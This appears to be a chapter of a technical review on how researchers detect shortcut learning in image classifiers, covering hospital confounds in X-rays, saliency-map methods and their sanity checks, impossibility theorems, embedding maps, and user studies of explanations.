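To show that a classifier relies on the hospital an image came from, researchers need to change how well the hospital predicts the label and see whether the classifier's performance changes. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did this with chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. In their data, 34.2 per cent of images from Mount Sinai Hospital showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test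 set. A network could also identify the hospital for more than 99.9 per cent of images from either source.

Zech and colleagues then built five sets of 20,000 patients. In each set, half the patients came from each hospital and 5 per cent overall had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a network on each set and tested it on new images from the same two hospitals and on images from a third source, in Indiana.

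| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks seemed to perform at the original hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The size of the performance loss in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

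Grisi and colleagues ran a similar test on tissue. They trained simple classifiers on the foundation models' embeddings, raising the correlation between hospital and tissue type from zero to complete while keeping the total for each hospital and each tissue type fixed. They then tested the classifiers on balanced images. The higher a foundation model's median margin, the less accuracy its classifiers tended to lose, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 at the original hospitals and 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones. The geometry of the embeddings therefore helps predict how readily a classifier will learn the shortcut, but whether it does also depends on its training data.

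Distances are more direct evidence when the classifier itself works by distance. de Jong and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common label among the patches closest to it. When it misclassified a patch, they checked which hospitals the neighbours with the wrong label came from. If the hospital had no influence, about 20 per cent of these neighbours would have come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95 per cent of the closest ones did.

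Testing a finished classifier on images from a new hospital is simpler, but the result is harder to interpret. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from another source. A shortcut would explain the loss, but so could differences in patients or labelling rules. Zech and colleagues also note that performance can be better at a new site. A test set from the original hospitals, balanced so that every combination of hospital and diagnosis is equally common, rules out some of these other explanations. On this set, a classifier that relies on the hospital will tend to call healthy patients ill at one hospital and ill patients healthy at the other.

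A tester who knows which features reveal the hospital can also alter the images. Zech and colleagues found that metal markers in the corners of X-rays were especially revealing, but covering them would not have been enough. They divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of these were each sufficient to identify the image's source with at least 95 per cent certainty.

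## Tests of saliency and attribution methods

An embedding map only positions whole images, so finding the part of an X-ray that reveals which hospital it came from calls for an attribution method. Most of these methods produce a heat map, and they differ mainly in which change to the image they consider. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a heat map is meaningful only together with the assumptions behind it.

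### Four formulas and their questions

In the formulas below, S_c(x) is the logit of class c for image x, and x_i is the brightness of pixel i.

The input gradient is ∂S_c/∂x_i, the rate at which the logit rises as the pixel gets brighter. To draw it, one usually takes the absolute value for each colour channel and shows the largest, as Krishna and Kamath (2026) describe in *Interpretability*, a university lecture. The gradient measures the effect of tiny changes, so if the logit has levelled off, the gradient is near zero even for a pixel whose removal would change the logit a lot.

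Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, where each channel is a grid of activations. If A^k_uv is the activation of channel k at position (u, v), and Z is the number of positions, then

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_uv ∂S_c/∂A^k_uv

heat at (u, v) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k_uv)

The result is a coarse map of the regions whose features tend to raise the score for class c. It leaves out evidence against the class.

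In networks such as ResNet-50, each number in the penultimate layer is the average of one channel over all positions. The gradient ∂S_c/∂A^k_uv is therefore w_ck/Z at every position, where w_ck is the final-layer weight for channel k, so α_k is also w_ck/Z. Before Grad-CAM discards the negative values, the heatmap values sum to w_c · h, the logit without its bias term, so the heatmap divides the final layer's calculation among the regions of the image.

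Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline image x′, which is often all black:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The integral averages the gradient over all the blends between the baseline and the image. The attributions for all the pixels add up to S_c(x) − S_c(x′), the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero because x_i equals x′_i, so a zebra's black stripes would get no attribution. The white stripes would get none if the baseline were white.

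Occlusion covers a patch of the image, for example with grey, and measures how far the logit falls. It can miss cues that occur in several places. In Zech and colleagues' X-rays, most regions were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so covering one might change little. Krishna and Kamath also warn that images with grey, black or blurred patches differ from the training images, and that this difference may affect the output.

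A small example shows how much the choice of change matters. Suppose a score depends on one pixel's brightness x through S = min(2x, 1), so it rises until the pixel reaches half brightness and then stays flat. The pixel is fully bright (x = 1).

| Method | Credit for the pixel |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | 0 |
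| Occlusion with black | 1 |
| Occlusion with mid-grey | 0 |

All five results are correct. Halving the pixel's brightness would have no effect, but turning it black would remove the whole score. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compared the heat maps at each stage with the originals. They did this with Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and with small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In a second test, they trained small networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training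 images but did no better than chance on new ones, so their heat maps should have differed from those of networks trained on the correct labels.

The maps from the input gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which removes negative values from the gradient as it passes back through the network, produced nearly the same maps when the weights became random. Its maps changed after training on shuffled labels, but they still highlighted most of the digit.

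Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the team randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of the pixels stayed similar when they ignored the signs of the values, but its correlation with the original ranking fell to about zero almost at once when they included the signs. The outline remained partly because the formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by x_i − x′_i, so the bird shows through even if the gradients are random.

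Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why edges tend to stand out in heat maps. In a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. This pattern of activity is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there and changes only at edges. A plain edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures that closely resembled some of the heat maps. A heat map that traces the outline of an animal may therefore look convincing even if it contains no information about the classifier.

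### Disputes over the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task influenced the result. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct heat map should highlight the digit, and a random network's heat map may well do so too. If it does, we can't judge the method by how similar the two maps are.

They designed tasks in which the heat maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. In one task, they joined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both pictures for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one. It also passed a test with altered MNIST digits. The evidence is mainly example pictures, but they are enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has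 learned.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test measures change. One common measure is SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones. It includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If a method outputs random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. The test would count this as a large change and rate the useless method highly.

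Binder and colleagues' second objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the network's output can't depend on it, whatever the upper layers do. A faithful heat map should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, where some connections skip layers, the logits remained correlated with their original values after Binder and colleagues randomised a layer.

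They also compared heat maps with the effects of blurring parts of the image. By this measure, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did better than the input gradient and integrated gradients. LRP starts with the logit and repeatedly divides it among the units of the layer below. Some of the team had developed LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their argument about noise doesn't depend on which method is best.

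Neither reply disputes that a heat map should depend on the network it explains. Failing the test is still a reason to look closer if the correct map should have changed. Passing is weaker evidence. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes modified versions of LRP and of the gradient multiplied by the input that lose the bird's outline after randomisation, but this doesn't show that the original map was right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the test. It reports a low similarity between its heat maps before and after randomisation and treats this as evidence that they show what the model sees, although noise would also produce a low similarity.

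### Planted cues

A more direct test is to give a network a known shortcut and check whether heat maps reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The images were hand or knee X-rays, or photographs of dogs.

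The test for whether a network had learned the shortcut added the cue to images that the network did not assign to the affected class, then measured the fraction that switched to that class. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue. Normal networks scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then used SSIM to compare each heat map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Every image in this comparison contained the tag, so a useful method should score high for networks that rely on the tag and low for those that don't.

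| Method | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: normal | Hands: relies on tag | Hands: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image.

On the dog photographs, the normal networks' heat maps matched the ideal map about as well as those of the networks that relied on the tag. The input gradient scored slightly higher for the normal networks. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the tag. The methods separated the two kinds of network better on the hand X-rays, but none reliably detected the use of background blur.

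The case is harder when a user doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on such images and concluded that the heat maps would not alert the user. For hand X-rays, however, three of the four methods produced maps with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39 between the two kinds of network, which they class as weak. But separately trained networks may produce different maps for many reasons, and the differences need not look like a tag.

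Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested whether such differences contain usable information. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained another classifier to identify which kind of network a heat map came from, and tested it on 30 unseen networks of each kind. On simple drawings of shapes, it was right about 80 per cent of the time for a small square, 83 per cent for a stripe and 72 per cent for noise. It was right 84 to 90 per cent of the time on images from the affected class without the cue.

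Heat maps can thus contain evidence of a shortcut that people often can't see. But the classifier learned from dozens of networks with the same cue, so whoever trained it had to know the cue already. The experiment therefore doesn't provide a way to find unknown cues.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the SSIM-based scores. In a test with invented heat maps, pure noise scored 0.965 out of 1 on the measure for known cues. The scores in the table are therefore best used to make comparisons within one set of images, not as absolute grades.

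### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits it gives to pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the average score over the baseline. It is linear if, for any network that adds up a separate function of each pixel, each pixel's credit depends only on that pixel's function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a pixel's contribution over many combinations of other pixels.

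Choose an image, a pixel and any two ways in which the score might respond to a change in that pixel. The theorem applies if the possible networks include certain simple functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks do. It then guarantees that two networks exist that respond in these two ways but give the pixel the same credit. A test based only on the credits can't distinguish them, and so

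specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling out one that is absent. Random guessing does equally well.

In the one-pixel example with a black baseline, S = min(2x, 1) gives a pixel at x = 1 a credit of 1, although dimming it slightly doesn't change the score. If instead S = |2x − 1|, the score is 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the pixel gets zero credit, but dimming it to 0.9 lowers the score to 0.8. Completeness makes the credit depend on the score at a distant baseline, which may be unrelated to how the score changes near the image.

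The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on convolutional networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They changed single pixels by up to a tenth of their range and checked whether each method could predict the direction of the effect, or whether the effect was unusually large. Integrated gradients, SHAP, the input gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the image) were all close to random guessing. These results matter less for someone who uses a heat map only to find a broad region, because a single pixel rarely has much effect on its own. The tests did not include Grad-CAM.

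Other theorems concern correlated features, which are common in photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) notes that a linear summary predictably fails to describe a highly non-linear model, and proves that attribution can fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes giving credit to groups instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable. If two pixels carry the same information, one trained network may rely on the first and another on the second, so a faithful ranking has to change from one network to the other.

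Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network on many altered inputs. In their example, a network is sensitive to a watermark covering ten pixels if a 5 per cent change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1 per cent. They calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would be enough to detect a sensitive network more than 90 per cent of the time and never label an insensitive one as sensitive. The calculation assumes a limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

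### Heat maps and embedding maps compared

| | Heat map | Map of penultimate-layer embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Images covered | One | All those in the sample |
| Compared with | A baseline, or the same image after a change | The other images |
| Effect of the final layer's weights | They help determine the heat | None |
| Prior suspicion | The viewer must choose an image and a class | The viewer can browse, but must recognise what a group shares |
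| Effect of adding other images | None, if the baseline is fixed | The layout can change |

The first stage of the randomisation test randomises only the final layer. This can change every answer the classifier gives, but it doesn't change a map of penultimate-layer embeddings. Similarly, when Glocker and colleagues attached a new final layer to predict race, the old and new classifiers had the same embedding map, though their heat maps could have differed.

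Randomising the layers below does change the embeddings, and a map of the untrained network is a useful control. If a group appears on both that map and the trained network's map, training may not have created it.

Each heat map covers a single image, so the conclusions a viewer draws about a classifier depend on which images they open. If 5 per cent of a class's photographs have a watermark, someone who checks 20 at random has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no watermarks. An embedding map can group the watermarked photographs together if the embeddings represent the watermark strongly enough.

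In an ImageNet example from Krishna and Kamath, Grad-CAM suggested that a ResNet was using watermarks to recognise the class "carton". The heat map of a single photograph can highlight a watermark that a viewer might have overlooked beside a large cardboard box. It can't show how many cartons have watermarks, or whether the network would classify other watermarked objects as cartons. As the dog photographs showed, a heat map may also highlight a mark that the network doesn't use.

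An embedding map might place the watermarked photographs together, so a viewer could notice them without already suspecting a problem and count how many had the label "carton". But the group would look the same even if the network represented watermarks in directions that affect no logit. The photographs might also share something else, such as a plain white background from the same online shop.

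Adding or removing the watermark can settle whether it affects the model's prediction. Krishna and Kamath describe ImageNet-W, a test that adds watermarks to other images and checks whether the prediction changes. A tester can count how many images switch to "carton", as Adebayo and colleagues did with their planted cues. As a control, the tester can add a different mark of the same size in the same position, since any mark there might have the same effect. Removing the watermark from real cartons is also useful, because a network may use the watermark and still recognise the box without it.

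### Combining the two

One way to combine the approaches is to compare the heat maps. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, made an LRP heat map for each image of a class, shrank the heat maps to a common size and grouped them by spectral clustering. In one collection, about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag, and the classifier, an older type than today's neural networks, relied on it. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed to "horse".

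Clustering heat maps saves the viewer from opening each one, and a group can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. The groups also reflect the class score, which an ordinary embedding map leaves out. But heat maps will form a group even if the attribution method highlights tags that the classifier ignores, so the pasted tag was essential evidence of whether the classifier used them. Tags are easy to group when they are in the same corner, but if their positions vary, they may scatter because their heat maps don't overlap. A blurred background may leave no distinct pattern.

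*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) presents an interactive tool for studying InceptionV1 that combines information from many images of each class. The tool records which channels respond most strongly to each image and counts how often each channel is among them for each class. A projection of these counts gives a map with one point per class. Beside the map, a graph for the chosen class shows its important channels and the strongest influences between them. In the graph for "tench", a kind of fish, a feature that looks like hands holding a fish draws on earlier features for people and scales.

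The graph gives a possible reason for a class's position on the map, which thumbnails alone can't do. Summit also covers all 1.2 million ImageNet training images and doesn't rely on one random patch per image, as the activation atlas does. But it combines the images into class totals, so if the network misclassifies tench photographed without people, neither view will show them as a separate group. The graph records how strongly channels influence one another on existing images, so testing whether the hands matter still requires photographs with the hands removed.

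Class association embedding builds a new map for producing heat maps. In *Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) train an encoder to split each image into two codes. One holds what distinguishes the classes, and the other holds everything else, such as the background. A decoder turns a pair of codes back into an image. During training, the program swaps the class codes of two images from different classes and penalises results that look unreal or don't change class.

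The class codes form a low-dimensional map. To explain a classifier's answer, the program moves an image's class code along a path towards another class, generating an image at each step until the answer changes. Comparing these images gives a heat map. Xie and colleagues report that their heat maps are more accurate than those from existing methods on five datasets.

A decoder can turn a position on this map back into a picture, and the changes look more natural than a grey patch. But as with CLIP, the map doesn't show which images the classifier treats as similar. The heat map also depends on the decoder. If nearly all the cartons in the training images have watermarks, the decoder may add a watermark whenever it turns something into a carton, even if the classifier responds only to the carton. Adding the watermark and the carton separately would show which of them changes the classifier's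 answer.

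## Experiments with people

A tester can check whether a classifier responds to a watermark by adding one to a photograph, but someone must first suspect that it does. Researchers have therefore tested whether neighbours, groups of images, maps and heat maps help people form correct beliefs about a classifier.

Some of these experiments show people a few neighbours of one image, some show a group of about 20 images, and a few show a whole collection at once. Results for one kind of display may not apply to another. For example, seeing three neighbours may help someone judge whether a single answer is wrong without showing how often the classifier makes that mistake.

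### Predicting the classifier's answer

In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 online workers to predict whether a classifier would label photographs as being about baseball. Each worker judged three blocks of 20 photographs and learned the classifier's answer after each photograph. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours on a t-SNE map.

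| Block | Correct predictions, photograph only | Correct predictions, neighbours group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no neighbours yet) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The neighbours improved people's predictions. But the classifier labelled 14 photographs correctly in every block, so anyone who named the true class each time would have scored 14. People with neighbours scored just above that on average, while the average for people without them was always below it.

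People also did better with neighbours when most of them belonged to the class that the classifier chose, and worse when few did. Glasgow and colleagues had picked photographs whose neighbours often came from the other class, so typical photographs might give a different result. They also took the neighbours from the flat map, while the classifier worked from the full list of 4,096 numbers, so some of the four may have been neighbours only on the map.

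Participants also said whether they themselves thought each photograph was about baseball. Those who saw only the photograph were right about 98 per cent of the time in every block. The other group was right 98.9 per cent of the time in the first block, but only 92.4 and 93.4 per cent once neighbours appeared. For one photograph, 56 per cent of this group gave the right class, compared with 99 per cent of those who saw it alone.

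Glasgow and colleagues suggest that the neighbours changed how people perceived the photograph. Some participants may instead have answered about the whole row of pictures. Either way, the surrounding thumbnails could influence the judgement of anyone who uses an embedding map to look for wrong labels. Showing label checkers each image on its own is safer.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested heat maps on a similar task. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a network would detect a given animal, either a cat or a horse, in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, everyone saw 12 training images with similar penultimate-layer embeddings. Six were correct detections, three were misses and three were false alarms. Half the participants also saw an LRP heat map for each of the 12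 training images, but not for the photograph itself.

People with heat maps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7 per cent of the time, and people without them 55.1 per cent of the time (p = 0.045). The network was wrong about eight of the 14 photographs, so someone who always predicted a mistake would have scored 57 per cent. But participants expected the network to be right in 67 per cent of cases. They predicted 79 per cent of its correct detections, 47 per cent of its false alarms and 37 per cent of its misses.

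People still found many errors unpredictable after seeing 12 similar images and the network's answers to them. Because everyone saw these neighbours, the experiment can't show how much the neighbours helped. Alqaraawi and colleagues used only photographs with middling class scores, because people in pilot studies had found the network's answers easy to predict when the score was high and almost unpredictable when it was low. The percentages may therefore not hold for photographs with higher or lower scores.

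The heat maps also changed what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network responded to, 84 per cent of those named by people with heat maps were things a heat map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55 per cent for people without. People with heat maps mentioned background and colour less often, so they could miss a failure caused by lighting or blur. Blur was also the planted cue that heat maps could not reliably reveal in tests by Adebayo and colleagues.

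### Accepting or rejecting an answer

In practice, people often need to decide whether to trust a particular answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 members of the public a photograph, a ResNet-34's label for it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Each person worked with one kind of display:

- the confidence alone;
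- a Grad-CAM heat map;
- a heat map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score;
- a heat map from a program that finds the most noticeable object and knows nothing about the classifier;
- the three training images of the predicted class with the nearest embeddings.

One group of participants judged ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and another judged only photographs of dogs. The images for each group included equal numbers of correctly classified photographs, misclassified photographs and adversarial images, which also fooled the network.

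| Display | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object finder | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown neighbours did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps. Everyone also saw three random training images of the predicted class before each question, so the advantage probably came from the neighbours' similarity to the photograph, not merely from seeing examples of the class.

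Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, so its heat maps depend on what the network has learned. Yet people did about as well with heat maps that had no connection to the network. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heat maps often highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong, which gives viewers little reason to reject a wrong label.

The dog results depend heavily on the mix of images. Across all three types, showing people neighbours lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs in practice, people shown neighbours did best, at 82.9 per cent. An automatic rule that accepted any label above a fixed confidence reached 81.1 per cent, and people shown the other displays did worse than the rule. Neighbours seem to have lowered accuracy on the adversarial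 images, where the network predicted a wrong but very similar breed and the nearest examples made the mistake look plausible.

Eleven researchers in machine learning and computer vision repeated the ImageNet task. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7 per cent of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heat maps were right 68.0 per cent of the time. The groups are tiny, but there is no sign that expertise makes heat maps the better choice.

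Neighbours taken only from the predicted class can't show that another class fits better. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested neighbours from several classes by asking 60 people whether a classifier had named the right species of bird. One group saw five neighbours from the predicted species, and the other saw one neighbour from each of the five species the classifier ranked as most likely.

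| | Five from the predicted species | One from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Correct decisions overall | 54.6% | 64.6% |

Seeing neighbours from five species instead of one made people more sceptical, so they caught more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. They made more correct decisions overall because the classifier was wrong about half of the images in the experiment. On the full test set, the classifier is right 88.6 per cent of the time, so accepting every answer would be correct that often. If people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones there at the same rates as in the experiment, they would decide correctly about 76 per cent of the time with neighbours from five species and about 83 per cent with neighbours from one.

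On these figures, showing neighbours from several species leads to more correct decisions only if the classifier is wrong more than about 29 per cent of the time. It could still be worthwhile at lower error rates if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. People might also behave differently when errors are rare. The experiment had no group without neighbours.

### Heat maps across many tasks

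Heat maps have been studied far more than any other kind of explanation. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications. Of the 47 studies that compared heat maps with no explanation, 55 per cent reported a benefit, 70 per cent no effect and 30 per cent harm. These figures overlap because one study can find different effects in different conditions. They don't measure the size of the effects, and only 53 per cent of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

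The task explains much of the variation. Heat maps rarely helped people classify an image themselves, but they often helped people notice that a classifier relied on something it shouldn't. Colin and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict a classifier's answers in three settings. Heat maps helped them detect a bias and learn how the classifier separated two similar kinds of leaf, but did not help when the classifier kept confusing two similar fox species. A heat map shows where the important pixels are, which is of little use if the same parts of the animal matter for both species.

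Achtibat and colleagues (2023) found that heat maps helped people recognise when a classifier relied on an artefact in the data, but helped less when it did not. This agrees with the planted-tag experiment, in which heat maps of dog photographs looked much the same whether or not the network used the tag. The benefit for detecting bias also depended on the method. Grad-CAM helped in this task, while people with integrated gradients did no better than chance.

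Adebayo and colleagues also tested people. Those who saw heat maps were less willing to recommend a biased classifier for sale, but they did not reject it completely. When the fault was different, such as wrong training labels, they tended to ignore the heat maps and rely on the classifier's answers.

Automatic scores are a poor substitute for experiments with people. One common score measures how well a heat map overlaps the object people marked in the image. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, the correlation between this score and the accuracy of people's decisions was at most 0.22.

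A single heat map can also leave out alternative evidence. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each ImageNet image into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that preserved at least 90 per cent of a network's confidence. Ten patches or fewer were enough for about 80 per cent of the images, and some images had several separate sets, each sufficient on its own. Their display shows several of these sets and how far the confidence falls as patches are removed.

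In an experiment, 100 people saw two partly covered versions of an image and guessed which one the network would score higher. Those with the new display were right significantly more often than those with an ordinary heat map. This task suited the new display, which already shows the effects of covering patches, so the result may not extend to other tasks.

### Groups of images

People can try to work out what a group of images has in common. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether photographs or synthetic images are better for this. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated a channel of InceptionV1, the network behind the activation atlas, and then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more.

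In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 92 per cent of the time after seeing photographs and 82 per cent after seeing synthetic images. Without either, their accuracy was close to chance. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between experts and others. With only one example image, accuracy fell to 73 per cent for photographs and 65 per cent for synthetic images.

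These results support keeping photographs on a map, or at least showing them beside the icons. However, they do not directly test the atlas, whose icons represent average activation vectors rather than single channels. Borowski and colleagues also drew the two new photographs from the extremes of each channel's range, which made the choice as easy as possible. Someone who can predict a channel's activation may still be unable to predict the classifier's final answer.

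Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) studied groups of errors in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, and describe their experiment as the first to check whether slice discovery helps people form correct beliefs about where a model fails. The model detected objects in MS-COCO photographs, and nobody had planted any failures in it.

Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images, with the network's errors outlined in red, and wrote a description of the kind of image on which the network seemed to fail. Some groups came from Domino, some came from PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the network's errors. The students did not know which method had produced a group. They wrote 180 descriptions, three for each group.

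For each description, Johnson and colleagues collected up to 40 matching photographs, whether or not the network had misclassified them. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the descriptions and left out the rest.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
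|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. This differs from the planted-failure tests, in which PlaneSpot came first on MS-COCO. Those tests measured whether a program recovered a known slice, whereas this one measured whether people described a real weakness correctly. Domino groups images by their CLIP embeddings, which may favour features that people can put into words. Johnson and colleagues also used CLIP to find candidate photographs for each description, which could have given Domino's groups a further advantage. Domino and PlaneSpot differ in both embeddings and clustering, so the experiment can't identify the reason.

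A clear theme was a poor guide to whether a description was correct. The number of images that fitted a description had almost no correlation (0.06) with whether it was correct. Even when at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, only 60 per cent of the descriptions were correct, about the same as for Domino and PlaneSpot overall. Both methods search for images that the classifier gets wrong, so they can produce misleading groups like the one in Plumb and colleagues' zebra example.

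The students often disagreed with one another as well. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three differed for 30 per cent. They all saw broccoli on pizza in one PlaneSpot group, but each saw something different in another. It is therefore worth having several people describe a suspicious cluster independently and testing each description separately.

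Fifteen students and five kinds of object are a small basis for ranking the methods. The matching photographs came from the test collection that the methods had searched, so they were a weaker check than new images would have been. Even so, more than a quarter of the best method's descriptions failed this check.

### Whole maps

Researchers have tested whole maps much less. *DendroMap* (2022) compares a t-SNE map, rearranged into a grid as in Karpathy's second layout, with a treemap. The treemap shows clusters of the full embeddings as nested rectangles filled with thumbnails. Twenty students explored pictures from CIFAR-100, completing seven tasks with each display.

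The students took about as long with one display as with the other. In the first task, they had to form four groups that covered as many of 40 classes as possible. They covered 82 per cent with the treemap and 73 per cent with the t-SNE grid, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). They also put slightly more classes into two groups with the treemap. These results give no reason to prefer the t-SNE grid for getting an overview. They also don't show whether either display is better than looking through images in random order, because every student had a display of the whole collection.

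In *Does the Layout Really Matter?*, Grossmann, Bernard and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate a classifier's accuracy from a plot of thumbnails with coloured borders showing the predicted classes. Some plots grouped the images strongly and others did not. People's estimates were fairly good and depended very little on the layout. The complexity of the images had a larger effect.

The layout could still matter for finding failures, even though it made little difference when people estimated overall accuracy. For that estimate, a viewer only needs to judge what share of the images have the wrong border, wherever those images are, but to find a slice, the viewer has to notice that several errors lie together.

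Research on image search provides some indirect evidence. *Improved Evaluation and Generation of Grid Layouts using Distance Preservation Quality* (2022) reports that sorting images by similarity helps people find images faster, and that people can take in several hundred sorted images at once. But *Evaluating Keyframe Layouts for Visual Known-Item Search in Homogeneous Collections* (2025) describes a drawback that Joos and colleagues had observed. People skip whole regions of similar images that don't resemble the target. They also overlooked the target more often in grids with eight columns than in grids with four, probably because the screen showed more thumbnails at a smaller size.

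Someone scanning an embedding map could make the same mistake and skip a uniform region that contains a few unusual errors. The risk is probably greater with thumbnails as small as those on Karpathy's map, though coloured borders around errors should help.

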